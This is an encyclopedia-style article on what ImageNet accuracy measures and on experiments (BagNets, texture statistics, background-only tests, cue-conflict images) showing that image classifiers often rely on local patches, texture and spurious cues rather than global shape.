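# Image classifiers that score well on ImageNet without using the features people use

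## What an ImageNet score measures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in an image. A classifier's ImageNet score is the share of test photographs it names correctly, and this has been the field's main measure of progress since 2010. Since the late 2010s, researchers have gathered evidence that a classifier can score well partly by using surface patterns, backgrounds and other properties that people hardly use to recognise things. Such a classifier may fail on a line drawing or a blurred photograph that a person can recognise with little trouble.

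### The task and its two scores

The full ImageNet collection holds about 14 million images under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts. An "ImageNet score" almost always refers to the classification task of a competition that ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and used only part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the task, which has 1,000 categories, none of them a subdivision of another. From 2012 on, the organisers supplied 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images whose labels they withheld. Some categories are narrower than others. Dog breeds make up 120 of them, and a house cat has to be labelled tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese or Egyptian cat because there is no general "cat" category.

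To find pictures, the organisers typed category names into several image search engines, widened the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers then looked at each candidate next to a definition of the category and voted on whether the object was there. The training images came from the existing collection. For validation and testing the organisers gathered new images by the same procedure and divided them at random. At test time, then, a classifier receives photographs that are new to it but that came through the same search engines and the same voting. If people like to photograph their cats on sofas, there will be cats on sofas in both sets. (The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels; later audits of the validation set put the rate much higher.)

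Each image carries one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to work out which of the two the organisers had in mind. They therefore let each program give five answers in order of confidence. If image *i* has the label $C_i$ and the program's ranked answers are $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots$, then over *N* images

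$$\text{top-}k \text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,C_i \in \{c_{i1},\dots,c_{ik}\}\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label is among the first *k* answers and 0 otherwise. Top-1 accuracy sets *k* to 1 and top-5 accuracy sets it to 5. Suppose a photograph has the label "Egyptian cat" and a classifier answers "tabby" first and "Egyptian cat" third: it fails by the top-1 count and passes by the top-5 count. The organisers found that both counts put the competitors in the same order and used top-5 alone from 2012. Papers today mostly give top-1.

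### How the score became a target

Competitions like the ImageNet challenge go back to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency spent years funding research based on grand promises about machine vision and translation. In the late 1980s it switched to narrowly defined problems, with public training data and scoring on examples withheld from the competitors. In such competitions, researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best score so far.

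Error rates on ImageNet fell quickly. The winner's top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team cut it to 16.4% with AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers; the runner-up had 26.2%. By 2014 nearly all of the 36 competing teams used the same type of network, and the best error was 6.7%. The organisers closed the competition in 2017, when the winner's error was 2.25%, because they regarded the task as solved. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), which proposes a format for documenting AI tests, gives human top-5 accuracy as 94.9%, but that figure comes from a single trained annotator. The paper also lists "Object Recognition; Visual Understanding" as the abilities that ImageNet evaluates, which are much broader than what the organisers scored.

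Researchers still use the ImageNet score, although the competition has ended. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) call ImageNet-1k (the 1,000-category set) the most widely used benchmark for vision backbones, the general-purpose networks on which other vision systems build. They take their own gains on it as "strong evidence" of better learning, but they also support this with tests on image generation and on labelling images pixel by pixel.

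### From image to label

All of these programs receive an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network, such as AlexNet, slides small filters over that grid. A filter is a set of weights covering a patch of, say, three by three pixels. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies filters to those results, and steps that shrink the grid between layers make each number depend on a larger region of the image. Most designs since the mid-2010s then average the last grid over all positions, which discards where in that grid each pattern occurred, and compute one score per category from the averages. The category with the highest score is the top-1 answer. The network learns its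 filters in training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many passes through the labelled images, to raise the score of the correct label. *MAPS* (2026), a set of synthetic 3D scenes for probing vision models, lists the top-1 accuracy of several standard convolutional networks: 56.52% for AlexNet, 76.13% for ResNet-50 (a 2015 design used throughout the literature) and 84.06% for ConvNeXt-Base, from 2022.

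A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image 224 pixels wide and high gives 196 patches. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. Without that information, nothing would indicate how the patches were arranged. It also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any patch. In every layer, a calculation called attention compares each token with all the others and mixes their contents in proportion to how well they match. Information from a cat's ear can therefore combine with information from its tail in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to do this. In the standard design, the network computes the category scores from the class token after the last layer. According to Wang and colleagues, a transformer that encodes only relative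 positions in a now common way treats an image and a copy with its patches flipped as equivalent, though they say this has little effect on simple tasks such as image classification. The best classifier they trained on ImageNet alone reached 86.0% top-1 accuracy.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from captions instead of category labels. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web moves the lists for an image and its own caption closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart, using what is called a contrastive loss (*AVA-Bench*, 2025). To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each category ("a photo of a tabby cat"), and the program picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot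 classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet pictures. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 84.37% for OpenCLIP H, a public model of the CLIP type. It also gives scores for chatbots that accept images, which receive the list of categories and write their answer as text. The best of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, scored 77.20%.

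The strongest classifiers score about 90%. Ramachandran and colleagues use a specialist transformer with a score of 90.94% as their reference, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims the state of the art for linear probing, at 89.3%. In linear probing, researchers freeze a network that has learned from other images and train only one last layer on ImageNet. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 86.0% above, because both models learned from large collections outside ImageNet.

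### What there is to use in a picture of a cat

A *cue* is any property of an image that carries information about the object in it. In a photograph of a tabby on a grey sofa, the cat's outline, stripes and colour are all cues. The sofa is also a cue, because sofas appear behind cats more often than behind sharks. A *feature* is a quantity that a network has learned to compute from the image, such as a number that grows with the amount of fine parallel striping in some region. Much of the dispute in this field concerns which features respond to which cues.

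*Texture* is a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same from place to place. Two small squares cut from the tabby's flank won't match hair for hair, but they will have about the same mix of stripe widths, directions and contrasts. *Local shape* is the form of a small part or stretch of contour: the triangle of an ear, the curve of a paw. *Global shape* is the arrangement of all the parts and contours, with the ears on top of the head, the head at one end of the body and the tail at the other. Cutting the photograph into a dozen pieces and shuffling them preserves the texture of the fur and the local shape of the ear but destroys the global shape. The word "shape" covers both local and global shape, so a classifier that uses ears and paws but ignores how they fit together is, in one sense, using shape.

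A *distribution shift* is a difference between the kind of images a classifier was trained on and the kind it is given later. A pencil sketch of the tabby would introduce one, as would a photograph of it in fog or on a beach. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. To make one, an attacker calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel's value slightly to reduce the score for "tabby", then makes all those changes together. The altered photograph can look identical to the original to a person and still make the classifier name an unrelated object.

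### Shape in human naming

The best-known evidence that people rely on shape comes from a study of word learning. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object with an invented name. They then asked which other objects, differing from the first in shape, size or texture, had the same name. All three groups gave more weight to shape than to size or texture. This preference grew between ages two and three and was much stronger in adults.

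The preference for shape was much weaker when the experimenters left out the name and asked young children only which objects went together. They concluded that the preference comes from learning a language and not from perception in general. The study is therefore a good guide to what people mean by an object's name, which is relevant to ImageNet because its classifiers also have to name objects. It is weaker evidence about which visual cues people use to recognise a cat at a glance, and it does not show that adults ignore fur.

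### From score to ability

Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in 1997, stated Goodhart's law as most people now quote it, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version concerns a single measure and is more sweeping than Goodhart's, which concerns a relation between two quantities that breaks when a policymaker acts on one to move the other. For ImageNet, the regularity would be the link between top-1 accuracy and the ability to recognise objects in general, and the pressure would come from more than a decade of choosing network designs and training methods by that accuracy. A gap between score and ability does not by itself prove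 that any of the law's several variants is at work, since the gap may have been there from the start.

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for qualities, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies it to AI and argues that many benchmarks are close to useless because their makers never gathered evidence of construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways that studies of AI tools can lack construct validity, and both also apply to tests of image classifiers. A test may cover only part of the ability, as when every cat appears in a clear colour photograph and none in a drawing. Or something other than the ability may raise the score,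 as when a classifier identifies a cat from the sofa it is sitting on.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a classifier's accuracy on a set of evaluation images estimates its accuracy on the whole population of images if three conditions hold. The evaluation images must be independent of the models, they must be a random sample from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough. For a classifier at 86%, random sampling shifts the result by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. Independence is less certain because researchers have compared designs on the same validation images since 2012, although Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such reuse widens the margin of error without always invalidating the estimate. Even if all three conditions hold, the conclusion covers only further photographs of the same kind. Extending it to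 other classification problems, or to image classification in general, requires extra assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show which features it uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate why in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all score equally well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position. They call such a rule a *shortcut*, meaning one that works on the benchmark but fails where the intended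 rule would still work. In ImageNet, features such as a tabby cat's outline, its stripes and the sofa it sits on also tend to occur together, and a classifier can use any combination of them that gives the right label.

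## Classifiers that score well without seeing whole objects

When several cues in a photograph predict the same label, researchers can test how useful each one is by removing the others. They have trained classifiers on small patches, texture statistics, backgrounds or scattered pixels alone, and in most cases the classifiers kept much of the usual accuracy.

### Patches without positions

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, the best-known of these classifiers. BagNet revives the bag of features, an approach from before deep learning. Earlier bag-of-features programs counted how often each of a fixed set of small image fragments occurred in a picture and classified the picture from the counts alone. The best of them reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

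A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the three-by-three filters have shrunk to a single pixel, so that information cannot spread beyond a small square. For each square patch of the image (9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version) the network computes 2,048 features. A weighted sum of these gives one number per category: the evidence that this patch provides for "tabby", for "tench" and so on. The network then averages the evidence for each category over all the patches, and the category with the highest average is its answer:

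$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of *P* patches, $f(x_p)$ is its list of features and $w_c$ holds the weights for category *c*. The formula has no term for a patch's position or neighbors, so summing over the patches in any order gives the same result.

One of Brendel and Bethge's examples is a photograph of a cleaver with some green cucumber at the top. Patches on the rim of the cucumber pieces contain a smooth green edge, much like an apple's, and give strong evidence for "Granny Smith", while patches on the blade give evidence for "cleaver". With made-up numbers, if 30 cucumber patches each add 9 points to "Granny Smith" and 40 blade patches each add 5 to "cleaver", "Granny Smith" wins by 270 to 200. The sum does not take into account that the green edges never join to form the outline of an apple, or that there is a handle at the end of the blade.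 BagNet-33 classified the photograph as "Granny Smith", as did VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network from 2014.

The errors are rarer than one might expect. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, give these top-5 accuracies on the validation images:

| Classifier | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | 70.0% |
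| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger sizes are slightly higher than those in the table, at 80.5% and 87.6%. A classifier that never combines information across more than 17 pixels is about as accurate as a single AlexNet, though the 2012 competition entry did better by averaging several. BagNet-33 makes nearly twice as many errors as ResNet-50 (13.6% against 7.1%). Top-5 scoring is also lenient, because a classifier that can't distinguish two kinds of striped cat can list both and be marked correct.

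A 33-pixel patch has room for an eye or a fingertip, so BagNets can use local shape, and it would be wrong to call them texture classifiers. When Brendel and Bethge mapped where the evidence came from, they found most of it on the contours and parts of objects, including the eyes and legs of animals, and very little in the background. The models relied on the beak to identify flamingos and on printed text to identify book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, the patches that gave the strongest evidence often showed human fingers against green, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNets can't use global shape unless the whole object fits inside a patch.

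### Texture statistics

An earlier experiment removed position in another way. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) wanted a description of texture that would be the same for any two samples of, say, gravel. They took VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and recorded how strongly each filter in a layer responded at each position. From these responses they computed a Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of filters:

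$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*. Suppose that one filter responds to fine stripes and another to orange, and that the image has only four positions. If the stripe responses are 2, 0, 1, 0 and the orange responses are 1, 0, 3, 0, the entry for the pair is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. Had the orange been in the second and fourth positions instead, the entry would be 0. The matrix thus records which patterns occur together and how strongly. Swapping the first position with the last, for both filters, still gives 5, because the matrix discards where in the image anything happened.

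Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last convolutional stage. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the complete network.

The classifier that Gatys and colleagues built shows that a network can discard the position of its final features with almost no loss of accuracy. ResNet-50 does much the same by design, since it averages its last grid over all positions. The Gatys result is weaker than the conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that texture is enough for ImageNet, because each response in the last stage of VGG-19 depends on a large region of the image. After sixteen layers of three-by-three filters and five halvings of the grid, that region is 268 pixels wide, while the images are 224 pixels wide. A single response near the centre could therefore detect ears above eyes above a muzzle, and the Gram matrix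 would retain that information. Gatys and colleagues saw a sign of this when they generated images to match a photograph's Gram matrices. The regions that kept their layout grew as they included deeper layers. BagNets are better evidence on whether the benchmark requires global shape, because no feature at any stage of a BagNet covers more than one patch.

### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

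BagNet-33 ignores the arrangement of parts and still names 86.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly within five guesses, which shows that a classifier can score well on the benchmark without using global shape. It doesn't show that ResNet-50 works the same way, which would take experiments on ResNet-50 itself. ResNet-50's additional 6.5 points might come from global shape, from pieces of intermediate size, or from better use of the same local features. The BagNet figures are also only a lower bound on the accuracy possible without global shape, since a better patch classifier could score higher.

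In one experiment on ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge rearranged images with the texture method of Gatys and colleagues, which makes many of the objects hard for people to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the method preserves the responses of a VGG network, so it may keep exactly the information VGG-16 uses. It also does not work with the features of ResNets or DenseNets, which are other kinds of convolutional network.

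A second experiment tested whether one part of an image changes how much a distant part affects the score. The researchers covered well-separated patches one at a time, added up the changes in the score, and compared the total with the change from covering all of them at once. In a BagNet the two must be equal. A network whose score depends on wheels appearing together with a frame and a saddle should show a difference. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks behaved less like one.

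They also used BagNets to predict which parts of an image other networks depend on. They covered the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 ranked highest, which together make up about an eighth of the image. VGG-16's average probability for its leading category dropped to 0.15, and that of ResNet-152, a much deeper network, dropped to 0.37. Covering the squares chosen by DeepLIFT, a method that inspects the tested network itself, had slightly less effect on VGG-16 (0.16) and clearly less on ResNet-152 (0.48). So the patches that matter to a BagNet matter to ordinary networks too. The test doesn't show whether ordinary networks also use the arrangement of parts, because covering a cat's eye both removes a local part and disturbs the layout of the face. BagNets and ordinary networks also do badly on the same categories, but little follows from this because some categories are hard for any method.

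Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part a similar bag-of-feature strategy". Their case is fairly good for VGG-16 but partial for the deeper networks, and they did not test vision transformers. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) makes the stronger claim that convolutional networks learn to label individual patches under standard training. However, its evidence for ordinary networks is again heat maps, which cannot show that the arrangement of patches adds nothing. Cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture indicate different classes, provide a more direct test.

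How well a classifier can score without seeing whole objects probably depends partly on the category. For *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) made a texture-only version of every ImageNet image by growing a new picture from two small pieces of the original. An ordinary ResNet-50 still had decent accuracy on some categories, and they name dishrags and plaques as cases where texture is the more important cue. They also trained networks on a subset of 100 categories to depend less on texture. Accuracy at naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognizing that it was a dog hardly changed (97.8% to 97.7%). ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so using coat texture helps a classifier score well, and it may be the right cue for telling breeds apart.

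### Backgrounds alone

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much an image's background reveals about the object in it. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. They then removed the objects in three ways. One version covered the object with a black rectangle, and another filled the rectangle with strips of the surrounding background. The third blacked out only the object's own pixels, which left its shape visible as a silhouette. Networks trained on any of these versions reached about 40–50% accuracy on test images of the same kind, compared with 11% for guessing.

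That is a result about the images. The same study also examined networks that had trained on ordinary photographs, and there the numbers depended heavily on the training set:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Unaltered images | Background only | Object on background from its own category | Object on background from a random category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine broad categories | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% |
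| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% |

The difference between the last two columns measures how much each network relies on the background, because cutting and pasting damages the images in both columns about equally. The difference is 14.3 percentage points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. The two networks have the same design and score almost the same on unaltered images, but the first relied on the background more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues considered two explanations, that full ImageNet has finer categories and that it has more images, but a preliminary check supported neither.

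Across the five ImageNet networks the researchers tested, background-only accuracy ranged from 11.9% to 20.7%, so the 40–50% figure would badly overstate what these networks do with backgrounds. Networks trained on the nine categories "required" the background for about 35% of images, meaning that they labelled the full photograph correctly but failed once the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those failures will come from the pasting itself. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's category, but they had deliberately searched for the worst one.

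The background fill also matters in such tests, because a network may react to a large black area itself. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places its cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds, so one can check whether a result depends on any one of them.

### Pixels that people cannot read

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested the most extreme restriction in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. From each image, they repeatedly deleted the pixels whose removal least reduced a trained network's confidence in its answer. On ImageNet, the convolutional network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to remain at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels lay near the image's border. In an image of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were patches of sky.

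A network's confidence on an image with most of its pixels removed could be peculiar to that network, so Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the remaining pixels. Inception v3, trained on 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, reached 71.4% top-1 accuracy on validation images reduced in the same way, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on complete images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, new networks reached 92–95% with 5% of the pixels, or about 50 per image. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced pictures averaged 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers did not test people on the reduced ImageNet images.

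These figures are hard to interpret because a trained network chose the surviving pixels after processing the entire picture, so their positions may reveal its answer. Carter and colleagues also ran a control with randomly chosen pixels, which avoids this problem. With these pixels, new networks reached only 50–54% on CIFAR-10, about five times the accuracy of guessing.

Pixels chosen with one CIFAR-10 network gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but only 26–29% on other networks trained on full images, including a second copy of the same design. Networks of other designs trained from scratch on those pixels did well in all six pairings. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the benchmark, but the networks would also be likely to do well if the choice of pixels encoded the label.

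### Searching ordinary classifiers for spurious cues

Later work has looked for particular cues that ordinary ImageNet classifiers use. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a cue spurious if it often appears with an object but doesn't imply that the object is present, and if a classifier has learned to use it. A spurious cue is harmful if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the object's label when the object is absent.

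Researchers looked at how a network's features varied across the training images in each category, which separates out groups such as hummingbirds at feeders. A program then altered a plain grey image to strengthen one such group's features. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, they treated the feeder as a possible spurious feature. This step gives readable pictures only for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, so they used one. One person checked ten candidates per category, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person reviewed the finds. They found 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 categories. An earlier search with looser criteria had reported 630 in 357 categories.

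The researchers then collected real photographs that contained the cue but not the object and tested ordinary networks on them as well. The networks labeled photographs of feeders "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeders, although "bee" is an ImageNet category. They labeled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Validation accuracy would hardly reveal these errors, because the validation set contains few feeders without hummingbirds.

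The test has 75 photographs for each of 100 of the cues. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a photograph of a hummingbird than to one of a feeder without a hummingbird. The overall score averages this over the categories, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 after training on ImageNet-1k alone and 0.910 when it was first trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has a separate "bird feeder" category. The best fine-tuned networks in the main comparison scored about 0.92. Every photograph in the test had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores compare networks on hard cases and don't measure how often such errors occur in general.

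*SpurLens* (2025) used the same 100 categories to test models that take text as well as images. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues per category, and the researchers looked for the one that most affected each model's accuracy. For the tench, the strongest cue was reeds for Llama 3.2, with an accuracy gap of 22 percentage points, and a fishing rod for LLaVA 1.6, with a gap of 18 points. Reeds were also the strongest cue for GPT-4o mini, with a gap of 5.3 points. For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, no model's gap exceeded 7 points.

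Some cues are things a person could not point to. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with broad ones for gradual changes in brightness and fine ones for detail such as hair. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of waves that are enough for a network to recognise a category. Their program keeps a random 60% of the waves, removes the rest from training images and measures the network's error on each category. It repeats this many times, takes the selections with the lowest error, and keeps 60% of the waves in each. After six rounds, about 5% of the waves remain.

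Both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise some categories from what remained after filtering, mostly texture-like patterns, but their accuracy on many others was close to zero. The reported measure counts only correct answers on images of the category being tested. A filter that made a network label every picture "zebra" would also score highly, so a high score is good evidence of a shortcut only if the same filter doesn't make the network label other animals "zebra" too.

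## Experiments that pit shape against texture or remove one of them

BagNets show that small patches are enough for a good ImageNet score, but not which cues an ordinary ResNet-50 uses. To find out, researchers have made images with the shape of one category and the texture of another, and recorded which category a network predicts. They have also removed one cue from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy the network loses. The results seem to disagree, because a standard ResNet-50 usually predicts the texture's category when the two cues conflict, yet it loses far more accuracy when researchers break up local shape than when they smooth away texture.

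### The cue-conflict experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* reports the best-known experiment with conflicting cues. The researchers started with 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bicycle, clock and oven. People and four ImageNet networks recognised almost all of them, in colour or in grey. When the researchers turned the objects into black silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and the gap grew when only thin edge lines remained. However, silhouettes and line drawings look very different from the training photographs, so the networks may have failed because of this distribution shift and not because they are bad at using shape.

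Cue-conflict images look more like photographs. The researchers made them with style transfer, which builds on the Gram matrices that Gatys and colleagues used to describe texture. Style transfer takes two pictures, such as a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. It adjusts the pixels of a third picture until a network's responses to it resemble the responses to the cat at each position, while its Gram matrices resemble those of the elephant skin. The result has the contours of a cat, with an elephant's grey wrinkles covering both the cat and the background. ResNet-50 labelled one such picture "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

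The researchers used 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so the "bottle" texture was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any source picture that one of the four networks misclassified. They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

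Ten people saw all 1,280 images. In each trial a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The main text gives the image's duration as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives it as 200, and only 200 fits the total trial length listed there. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions asked for the category they saw and added that "there is no right or wrong answer". For the networks, a program combined the probabilities of the ImageNet categories that belong to each of the 16 (Indian and African elephants both count towards "elephant"), ignored all other categories and took the highest result.

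If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither cue. If a network names the shape in 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 700 and something else in 300, its shape bias is 200/900, or 22%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks were biased toward texture, with shape biases of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (a convolutional network from 2014), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

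Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like the first group. Those told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a substantial shape bias, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. The researchers also found a texture bias in much deeper networks, in much smaller ones, and in one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. But training can reverse the texture bias. A ResNet-50 trained on copies of ImageNet in the style of random paintings had a shape bias of 81%.

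### Scores of later models

Larger models and models that learn from text have since moved closer to the human score. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) claimed that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers, matched people more closely than any earlier model. Three image generators soon passed it. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported a shape bias of 99% for Google's Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Google's Parti. Individual people in the original experiment ranged from 92% to 99%.

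An image generator can work as a classifier if a program checks which category's description best accounts for the picture. With Imagen or Stable Diffusion, the program adds noise to the picture, has the model remove it guided by each description in turn ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of an elephant"), and chooses the description that gives the most accurate reconstruction. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) suggests that noise removal is why these models lack the texture bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because Parti builds a picture piece by piece without removing noise and still scored 92%.

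CLIP and the chatbots that accept images fall in between. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured a shape bias of about 60% for CLIP ViT-L/14. When the chatbots classified the conflict images by choosing from a lettered list of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they wrote a short caption instead, their average shape bias was slightly higher (63.9% against 61.6%), but the captions named the shape or texture category less often than the multiple-choice answers did.

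Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adding a language model changes how the system uses visual cues, and that vision-language models lean more towards shape than their image networks do. Their direct comparisons give the second claim little support. They compared eleven models with the image networks inside them. Shape bias was higher in the full model in five cases and lower in six, and only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Their evidence that language can change the answers is stronger. Rewording the question moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little change in accuracy, and steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape.

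*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested networks that learn to classify and generate images at the same time. Shape bias varied with the weight given to each task, and also varied a great deal from one object to another. The version that learned only to generate gave erratic answers because its classification layer was never trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks guided by text during training shifted markedly towards shape on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

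### Problems with the conflict images

In style transfer, the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much this matters by fading the background to white in six steps. They borrowed their procedure from studies of word learning in children. Each trial compared a reference image with one that had the same shape and one that had the same texture. The researchers measured which of the two was closer to the reference, using features from the network's second-to-last layer. One of the two is always closer, so no trials are discarded.

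The standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 2% of trials with the original background. With a white background, it had a slight shape bias, and two vision transformers (one of them CLIP) had a shape bias of 70–80%. The supervised networks showed a similar pattern when the researchers scored by category, as in the original method. Background texture therefore accounts for much of the low score.

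The absolute figures from the three-image test are less trustworthy. A ResNet-50 with random weights also had a fairly strong shape bias. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that it was responding to overlapping pixels, because the reference and its shape match had the same outline in the same place. When they moved the objects to random positions, all the models still favoured shape. But the shape match always had exactly the same outline as the reference, so the test doesn't show that a network would group together two cats in different poses. In a version with unfamiliar shapes and textures, which was closer to the studies with children, shape bias was lower overall, and trained networks chose shape more often than untrained ones.

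*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also raises the background problem, along with two others. One is that the "texture" in these images also carries colour and local shape. The clock texture, for example, comes from a photograph of many clocks, so a network that answers "clock" to an aeroplane in this texture may have detected small round dials, which would be a use of shape. Geirhos and colleagues knew that their textures contained such elements and accepted them, because they counted many bottles together as a texture, though not a single bottle. Under that definition, a network can have a strong texture bias and still rely heavily on local shape.

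The other objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. This would affect the human score but not the networks' scores. Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their experiment but included no conflict images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

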